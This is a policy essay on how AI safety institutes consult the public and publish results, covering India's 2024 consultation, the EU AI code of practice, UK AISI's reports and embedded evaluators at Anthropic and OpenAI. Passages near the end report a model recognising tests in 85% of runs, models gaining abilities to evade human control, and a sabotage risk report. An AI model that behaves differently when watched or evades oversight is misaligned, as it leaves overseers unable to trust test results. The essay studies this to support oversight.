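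Choosing participants by lot, within quotas for characteristics such as age and sex, suits this kind of question because neither a minister nor a lobbyist can decide who attends. But it is a poor way to find people with rare experiences. If a harm has affected one person in 1,000, a random group of 18 has less than a 2% chance of including anyone affected. An institute that wants to learn about such harms should let any group nominate people who have experienced them. Those people can then appear before the jury as witnesses.

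### Who gets heard

People may have a claim to be heard even when they know nothing new and are unlikely to change the result. This may hold even for an institute that only advises ministers and issues no fines or bans, because its choice of tests affects which harms those ministers learn about. When the British government removed bias from its institute's remit, people whom biased systems treat badly lost a public body that might have documented the harm.

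It is hard to say who should speak for the public. Charities appoint themselves to the role, and their donors may have different priorities from the people the charities represent. Even when a meeting is open to all, the organisations that can afford to attend tend to dominate it.

Internet governance has a long record of dialogue with civil society and the public. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates domain names, lets anyone take part in its meetings. But its policy council for domains such as .com has two voting houses. Companies that manage or sell domain names hold six of the seven votes in one, and non-commercial groups hold six of the 13 votes in the other. An ordinary motion needs a majority in both houses, so these companies can block a rule they dislike. Non-commercial groups are much better represented at the Internet Governance Forum,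 an annual United Nations meeting that makes no binding decisions.

The political scientist Madeline Carr argued in 2015 that such arrangements largely reinforce the power of the US government and private companies, while the presence of civil society makes them look more legitimate. Corinne Cath, an anthropologist, studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards and lets anyone join its mailing lists for free. In *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023), she described a combative culture that keeps many people out, even though no rule excludes them.

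*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that industry supplies most members of the committee writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Academics and civil society may join, but few do, often because they lack the money or don't know about it.

Paying people to take part removes one obstacle. The EU already funds consumer, environmental and trade union organisations to work on technical standards, though companies still outnumber them. A safety institute could pay small organisations and individuals a fixed daily rate that covers reading as well as meetings. A research council or similar body should handle the payments, so that a charity can criticise the institute without fear of losing its payments.

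### Whether trust protects an institute

The evidence for the fourth argument is mixed. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body set up in the 1980s, became famous for panels in which ordinary citizens questioned experts about new technologies, and other countries copied its method. In 2011 the Danish government decided to stop funding it as a public body, and it survived only by becoming a private foundation.

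In 2010, the UK government announced that it would abolish the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment, and give its work to other bodies. It consulted on the plan in 2012, most respondents opposed it, and the authority still exists. Its supporters had time to organise because ministers had to consult before they could act, whereas the Danish government acted through the annual budget. If that explains the difference, public trust helps most when a law slows the government down, and UK AISI has no such protection.

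Support from many organisations may also be shallow: there was no public mass departure from the American consortium when the government changed its purpose.

Consultation can even reduce trust if people see that it had no effect. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French citizens chosen by lot drew up proposals on climate policy, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He rejected some, and the government weakened many others. At their last session, the members rated the government's treatment of their proposals at a little over three out of ten. A more modest promise would have been safer. An institute can't promise to follow a panel's advice, but it can promise to publish a reason whenever it doesn't.

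### India's 2024 consultation

India asked outsiders what its institute should look like before announcing one. In June 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) had urged the government to bring the main stakeholders together. Mohanty and Bharadwaj expected companies to support an institute, partly because national testing capacity might help counteract burdensome regulation. A September article from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found more suspicion in industry, where some feared having another office to deal with.

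Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, chaired the technology ministry's meeting on 7 October. According to Odisha Bytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), which relays a Hindustan Times report, the ministry had sent out two sets of questions. One covered the institute's objectives, structure and partners, and how it could develop safety tools suited to India. The other covered how to build partnerships and win stakeholders' support. The ministry seems to have decided on the institute's legal powers beforehand, since it was already planning a body that would help set standards but not regulate anyone.

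*BSA Provides Guidance on India AI Safety Institute* (Sanzgiri, 2024) lists 12 organisations that received the questions, besides several Indian Institutes of Technology. Eight were companies or industry associations, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only two, the Digital Empowerment Foundation and Access Now, were civil society groups. The list may be incomplete, and some recipients may not have attended. In December the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that it had consulted people from industry, academia, civil society and international bodies.

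The clearest agreement came from a separate meeting, where the law firm Ikigai Law gathered more than 20 people from these groups, government and foreign embassies. Its account, *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025), reports a consensus that the institute should have no regulatory powers. The ministry also wanted this, and the choice of participants may have contributed to the consensus. Ikigai advises technology companies, and IndiaAI's *MeitY, UNESCO hold stakeholder consultation on AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* names it as the ministry's partner in another series of consultations.

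The participants disagreed more about structure. Several wanted a central hub with regional partners, while others discussed a consortium or a more decentralised arrangement. Some wanted India to join the international network of institutes quickly, and some warned against copying Western ideas of safety.

The Digital Empowerment Foundation wanted the institute to do much more than advise and research. It asked the institute to help develop bodies that would hear grievances from people harmed by AI. It also proposed that every AI innovation have a safety committee with an outside member, like the committees that Indian employers must set up to hear complaints of sexual harassment. Nobody could deploy the innovation without the committee's clearance. Compulsory clearance would be a form of regulation, so the proposal doesn't fit the consensus at Ikigai's meeting.

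| Suggestion | Main supporters | In the institute as built |
|---|---|---|
| No regulatory powers | Ministry, Ikigai's participants | Yes |
| A hub with partner institutions | Several of Ikigai's participants, Sahiba | Yes |
| Research suited to Indian languages and society | Nearly everyone | Yes, in the mandate |
| Civil society among the partners | Sahiba | Partly: charities could apply |
| A mixed board with at least 20% of seats for civil society | Digital Empowerment Foundation | No |
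| Grievance bodies | Digital Empowerment Foundation | No |
| Committee clearance before deployment | Digital Empowerment Foundation | No |

*India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) assigned strategic oversight to an AI Governance Group and an expert committee, and left the institute with technical validation and safety research. The closest thing to a grievance body is a national incident database, part of a later proposal described in The Mainstream's *India proposes techno-legal framework to guide responsible AI growth*. The database would record safety failures and biased outcomes, which might help officials spot patterns, but someone who has lost a benefit because of a faulty system needs a person who can correct the decision.

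Most of the suggestions the ministry adopted were ones that it already favoured or that required little of it. It might have adopted them without a consultation. The ministry doesn't seem to have published the submissions or its reasons for rejecting any of them, so the foundation can't tell whether officials found a flaw in its proposals or never read them.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union ran a much larger consultation in 2024 and 2025 on a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their broad duties under the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that companies that don't sign must show another way that they obey the act.

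The European AI Office organised the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and received almost 430 submissions to an initial consultation, according to the European Commission's *Kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online* (2024). Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first meeting on 30 September 2024. They divided into four working groups, and the AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups and write the drafts. In a farewell message reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 feedback responses by the end of the process.

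Most participants had little chance to speak. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* lists four ways to contribute: online polls, a form for questions, a questionnaire, and ten speaking slots at each meeting. If every slot was filled at all 18 meetings, there was about one speaking slot for every eight participants over ten months.

The text changed a great deal from one draft to the next, and not always in the same direction.

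| Draft | Date | Discrimination and fundamental rights | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 2024 | Large-scale discrimination among the main risks | Measures against outputs that resemble protected works, including in products built on a model |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | Discrimination still a main risk; new optional list for others | Measures on similar outputs limited to the model itself |
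| Third | 11 March 2025 | Moved to the optional list | Several duties reduced to "reasonable efforts" |
| Final | 10 July 2025 | Outside the four risks that every signatory must assess, but developers must consider them when looking for further risks | Firm commitments replace "best efforts" |

Consultation had the clearest effect where companies and civil society shared an objection. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, recalls that both criticised an early proposal for products built on the models. It also feared that another measure would in practice require filters on AI output, which could threaten users' rights. The drafters dropped that measure in the second draft.

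Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reports that Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for discrimination to become an optional risk in the EU's general-purpose AI code. The third draft made this change, though that doesn't prove that lobbying caused it. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general-purpose AI code*, the drafters explained that developers can't foresee every use of a general model, so the firms that build products with it should deal with risks to rights.

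Rights groups answered in an open letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that these risks also depend on how a developer trains its model. They complained that an optional list would let companies choose which risks to investigate, and that outside assessors would then examine only those risks. The final text partly addressed their complaints. Freshfields' *The final general-purpose AI code of practice* describes how the copyright chapter also became stricter, so companies lost some of what they had gained in the third draft.

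### Complaints from both sides

Developers had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justified this on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, other participants never received the promised minutes. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled being told there that only minor changes were still possible. In the ordinary meetings, people submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they liked. They couldn't unmute themselves and could react to speakers only with emojis.

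Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, because few companies build such models, but the developers had better access than anyone else. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a document in the German parliament's lobby register, described the working groups as led by civil society. But the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* puts civil society's share of participants at 11%, against nearly half for industry as a whole.

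Companies also had more leverage when they threatened to leave, because the EU AI Code of Practice would have been nearly useless if the largest developers had all refused to sign. When Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, walked out, the drafting went on without it. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) criticised the Commission for giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. Meta still refused to sign. A safety institute that has only voluntary access to models faces the same pressure to accommodate companies when it consults.

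Outside contractors had a less visible influence. The Commission hired consultancies to support the drafting, and insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that these firms reviewed or summarised written comments. One of the firms had won a Microsoft partner award. Euronews (2025) reported that campaigners were taking a complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. No drafter can give equal attention to 1,600 responses, so whoever summarises them has some control over the debate, though nobody has shown that a summary was biased. Publishing the responses next to the summary would let outsiders check it.

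The process was both rushed and late. Participants had from 19 December to 15 January, over Christmas, to comment on the second draft. The chairs admitted in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they had had little time since the previous round and had concentrated on clarifications and details. CCIA, a technology industry association, called the process rushed in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) and accused the drafters of reviving ideas that legislators had rejected, including compulsory outside assessments. Writers' groups also complained about the speed. The code still missed its legal deadline of 2 May by ten weeks (Marcelin and Apraxine, *The European Union's AI code of practice*, 2025).

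A ten-week delay is tolerable for rules meant to last for years, but far too long for testing a model that a company plans to release next week. An institute should therefore consult on its priorities and standing methods, perhaps once a year, and run individual tests without consulting anyone.

Independent chairs also made it less clear who was responsible for the result. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code sometimes exempts developers from keeping information on energy use that the AI Act requires. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole, not amend it. The complaint led to an inquiry, which the Ombudsman opened on 19 February (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). A safety institute can keep responsibility clear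 by letting independent people run a consultation while its own director signs the decision and answers for it.

Despite these faults, the consultation produced a compromise code that OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Brando Benifei, one of the parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that parliamentarians had secured important provisions on rights and copyright, while developers had won important concessions. The human rights group WITNESS called the final text a significant step forward in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, but still objected to the closed meetings with industry.

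### Open and restricted meetings

Some closed meetings are unavoidable, because more than a thousand participants wouldn't keep a dangerous test result secret for long.

An institute should restrict meetings according to what people need to discuss, whereas the EU restricted its workshops according to who was attending. The public doesn't need to see dangerous instructions to debate whether the institute spends too much on biological risks and too little on fraud. If a question depends on secret results, the institute can invite a few outsiders with security clearance, including some from universities and civil society. Britain has done something similar in counter-terrorism for decades. An independent reviewer, usually a senior lawyer from outside government, sees secret material and publishes reports on how the laws work.

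Trade secrets also justify a closed meeting, but companies may claim them too readily. For every closed meeting, the institute should publish a summary of who attended, what they discussed and why it was closed. It should send this summary to participants in the open meetings in time for them to respond.

### A dialogue cycle

Suppose an institute can staff two studies of chatbots that people use for emotional support and must decide which harms to study. It could make that decision in about 18 weeks.

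1. **Ask a question that is still open (week 1).** The institute publishes the question, the budget and anything it has already decided. Here it would explain that it will do two studies and that it has no power to ban a product.
2. **Collect evidence and nominations (weeks 2 to 7).** Anyone can write in or nominate a witness, such as a former user, a parent or a crisis-line worker. Small organisations can claim a fixed payment.
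3. **Publish what came in (weeks 8 and 9).** The institute releases the responses, removing personal details and dangerous information, along with a summary and a note of who funds each organisation. Contributors have a week to correct the summary.
4. **Check the facts with developers (week 10).** Companies explain how their products work and point out mistakes. The institute closes only the parts that involve real secrets, and publishes a record within a week.
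5. **Put the value judgement to a panel (weeks 11 to 13).** Twenty-four people chosen by lot meet over two weekends, with pay, travel and childcare. They question witnesses, developers and testers, then rank the harms and give their reasons, including those of the minority.
6. **Publish a draft decision (weeks 14 to 16).** The institute's scientists work out which of the panel's priorities they can test properly. Everybody has two weeks to comment on the draft, and companies get no separate round.
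7. **Publish the response (week 18).** Under the director's name, the institute lists each main recommendation, whether it accepted it and why. If the panel put emotional dependence first but the scientists have no reliable way to measure it yet, the response explains the problem and gives a date for trying again. Ministers and companies receive the document at the same time as the public.

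## Publication rules and accountability

An institute can send its consultation reply to everyone on the same day. Publishing a test result takes longer, because the company needs time to fix any flaw and security officials want to check that the report won't help an attacker. These are good reasons for delay, but someone who simply dislikes a result can also use them to delay its publication.

### From the test to the public

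UK AISI doesn't seem to have published its approval procedure, but a finding about a company's unreleased model normally has to pass through something like the six steps below. Someone can delay or drop the finding at any step without outsiders knowing.

| Step | Who decides | How a finding can disappear | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Testers and their managers | They call an awkward result inconclusive and never write it up | A register of tests, filled in before each one starts |
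| Internal review | Senior scientists | They ask for more runs until the model is out of date | The date of the first draft, printed in the report |
| Company comments | The company, then the institute | The company asks for deletions or more time, and the institute gives way | A log of requests and replies |
| Security check | Security officials | They remove a passage or block the whole report | A count of removals by type |
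| Final approval | The director, and perhaps a minister | Nobody signs | A fixed deadline |
| Release | The institute or the company | Only the company publishes, and it leaves the finding out | A list of findings sent to companies |

Developers publish "system cards" that describe a new model and its tests, and these often contain the only public account of what an institute found. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reports the institutes' findings there "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide what is relevant.

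Companies also want time before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time to fix findings among the seven principles OpenAI wants outside assessors to follow. Software security has a workable version of this in Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software. It normally gives the maker 90 days and then publishes even if the maker has done nothing, so stalling gains the maker little. This approach is harder to apply to AI because a company may have no quick way to remove a dangerous skill from a model.

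### What UK AISI publishes

Ministers promised a lot of openness at the start. Rishi Sunak said the institute's work would be "made available to the world", Tech Monitor reported. The science secretary told a House of Lords committee that governments had a key role in "providing publicly accountable evaluations" (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute was more cautious when it described its methods in February 2024. It planned to publish a selection of results and keep the details of its tests confidential, so that nobody could game them.

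In May 2024 the UK institute published results for five models identified only by colours. It has since named more of the models it tests. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), this made other governments want to work with the institute. The institute also publishes research papers, including a study of persuasion that appeared in *Science*.

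The UK AI Security Institute's broadest publication is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of 18 December 2025, which draws on two years of tests. The House of Lords Library cites the report's finding that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control are improving. The report mostly gives trends across models instead of results for each one. These trends are enough to warn a minister, but they don't help a hospital choose between two products or make any single company accountable for its models.

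The institute does not publish its weapons tests, working methods for defeating safeguards or the full reports it sends to companies. Most of this secrecy is easy to defend, but the lack of a complete public list of the models it has tested, with dates, is harder to justify. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a count of "dozens of vulnerabilities" from the science department's annual report and accounts. Parliament can tell from such a total that the testers are busy, but not which companies were slow to fix the vulnerabilities. As long as the institute chooses which results to release, readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical.

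### The letter to the prime minister

In November 2026, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter. They wrote that they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read this passage aloud to the Liaison Committee, according to the transcript Byrne published online in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

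ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises the evidence. OpenAI reported that for each day its researchers work, they each direct nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitoring had flagged about 100,000 records of its agents' work, of which people had read about 50. The letter also repeated the institute's finding that the cyber tasks AI can complete are lengthening faster and faster. They had once doubled in length only every eight months, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

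Several of these figures are the companies' own, so the directors were partly passing on what developers had disclosed. But they also reported a finding from the institute's tests that was awkward for the institute, which directors who only wanted to please would probably have left out. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised in 85% of runs that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise this. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the institute's other results may be too reassuring.

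The way the letter was published makes it look much more like government policy. The Prime Minister's Office announced Burnham's position at 15:14 on 30 November and published the letter ten minutes later. GOV.UK lists his office, not the institute, as the sender. Burnham used the letter to introduce four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. He also told the MPs that his intervention had come from the institute and from talks with the leading laboratories, including Anthropic.

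So the letter was frank advice that the prime minister chose to use. It shows that the directors can tell him something alarming, but not that they could have published it if he had preferred silence. The Bank of England is in a stronger position. When ministers wrote to it about AI in January 2026, it published its reply, *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026), on its own website. The Climate Change Committee, which advises on emissions, is better protected still, because the law requires it to report to Parliament every year and the government to respond. If UK AISI had to send Parliament a letter every year, the timing would not depend on a prime minister's plans, and people would notice if the letter didn't arrive.

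### The terms private evaluators got

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to its employees'. It compared the six to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

Even narrow redactions can remove the most important evidence. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, raised these redactions with Burnham at the November hearing.

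OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The details differ between assessors, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show.

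| Assessor | People and time | What the company can keep out | What the assessor can still disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Narrow redactions | Its conclusions, and the fact that evidence is missing |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable; what employees said, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit its conclusions |
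| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Non-public information; all results on models used only inside OpenAI | What access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Other researchers were harsher about the whole programme, telling NPR that it fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

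A public institute could adopt several of these terms immediately. The most valuable is Apollo's rule that a company may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce's public record of refused access would also help. If UK AISI had kept one, the public would have learned from the institute, not from journalists, that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so managers can't keep bad news from the people who oversee them.

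Other terms suit a public body less well. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who come on site, but a government can vet its own testers and shouldn't let a company choose them. An institute also shouldn't accept a permanent ban on publishing results about models that a company uses only internally, since the public has no other way of learning about them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers a compromise. METR assessed companies instead of individual models, gave each company a private report, let the company approve the release of non-public facts, and then wrote a public report. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company had released anything.

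Companies that accept such terms from small non-profits can hardly call them unreasonable when a government asks for the same terms. But the OpenAI arrangements are short pilots that OpenAI can decline to renew.

### Who checks the institute

An institute that nobody can overrule may still waste money, run bad tests or become too sympathetic to the companies it works with. Someone therefore needs the power to question the institute, but not to dictate its results.

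Parliament is the obvious first body to hold an institute accountable, but UK AISI has not always made this easy. In July 2026 Byrne's committee asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI and work. Byrne wrote to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had only just received a reply, and that the date offered fell in a parliamentary recess (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Byrne added that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The institute was changing departments that summer, which may explain the two-month delay but does not excuse it.

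Under government guidance, officials who give evidence to Parliament do so on behalf of ministers and under their direction. Similarly, in a 2025 letter from DSIT, Peter Kyle promised that he, not the institute, would keep both Houses informed. A founding act could let the director testify in person and disagree with a minister, as the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility can.

The National Audit Office audits government departments' accounts for Parliament and can investigate whether they spend money well. By law it can't question the merits of a policy, so it could examine how many of UK AISI's tests finished before the model's release, or how many reported flaws companies fixed, but not whether the institute's remit should include bias. The institute is a small part of its department's spending, and auditors may never examine it separately unless MPs ask them to.

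Anyone can send the institute a freedom of information request, because it is part of a government department. The law's exemptions for national security, confidential information, commercial interests and policy advice together cover most test results, so requests are more likely to produce parts of an agreement or lists of meetings with companies. Making the institute more independent could make it less open, because Parliament could exempt it from the law, as it did with ARIA when it set that agency up.

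Journals provide outside scientific review of public research, but they cannot review secret weapons tests. The United States has long used JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, to review classified work. The Pentagon ended its contract with JASON in 2019, and the group survived because another agency took over. A safety institute's review panel should therefore not depend on the department whose work it reviews.

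The last safeguard is staff who report wrongdoing. British law protects them unless the disclosure is itself a crime, as disclosing secret information often is. A tester who thought that a minister had suppressed a finding about weapons therefore couldn't safely take it to a newspaper. The law should name someone with security clearance outside the department to whom testers can report. American federal staff can go to the Office of Special Counsel, but President Trump dismissed its head in February 2025 without giving any of the reasons for dismissal listed in the law.

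### Three publication rules

The following rules would leave real secrets protected and make it harder to hide anything else.

1. **Deadline.** The institute publishes a report, or at least a summary, within 90 days of finishing a test. The director can extend this once, by 30 days, and has to announce the extension.
2. **Redaction log.** Each report lists what is missing, roughly how long it was, who asked for its removal and why. The institute adds whether the removal affects its conclusions.
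3. **Full report to a committee.** A legislative committee with security clearance receives the complete text on the day the public version appears.

Scientists who are not yet sure of their findings can still meet a publication deadline by labelling a summary as provisional, and official statisticians already work to dates announced in advance. A more serious problem is that a company might not submit a model voluntarily if it knew that a report would follow, especially if it never planned to release the model. A deadline that started only at release would never apply to such a model. Until the institute has a legal right of access, it may have to report on unreleased models without naming them.

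Readers may learn something sensitive from the log itself. If it shows that officials removed three pages on biological weapons, readers may guess that the model is good at something dangerous. The institute could use broad categories and publish the most sensitive entries together twice a year. Companies may also cite "commercial confidentiality" for everything, so someone else has to judge their reasons. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR saw the unredacted text and assessed the redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. A log can also be short. Sato, who works at METR, listed what was missing from METR's report on GPT-5 in three lines, and added that the omissions had not changed the report's conclusions or tone.

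Companies will worry that a committee might leak their trade secrets, which would interest competitors as well as journalists. MPs worry that once they have read something in confidence, they can no longer talk about it. The committee should at least be free to say publicly that a published report is misleading, without giving details.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee reads secret material, but the prime minister has to clear its reports before publication and can keep passages out of them. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference in British politics and expected clearance within about ten days. He cleared it only after the general election that December, and it came out in July 2020. The public knew about the delay at the time because the committee's chair, Dominic Grieve, complained openly, which a Cabinet Office official could not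 have done without risking dismissal.
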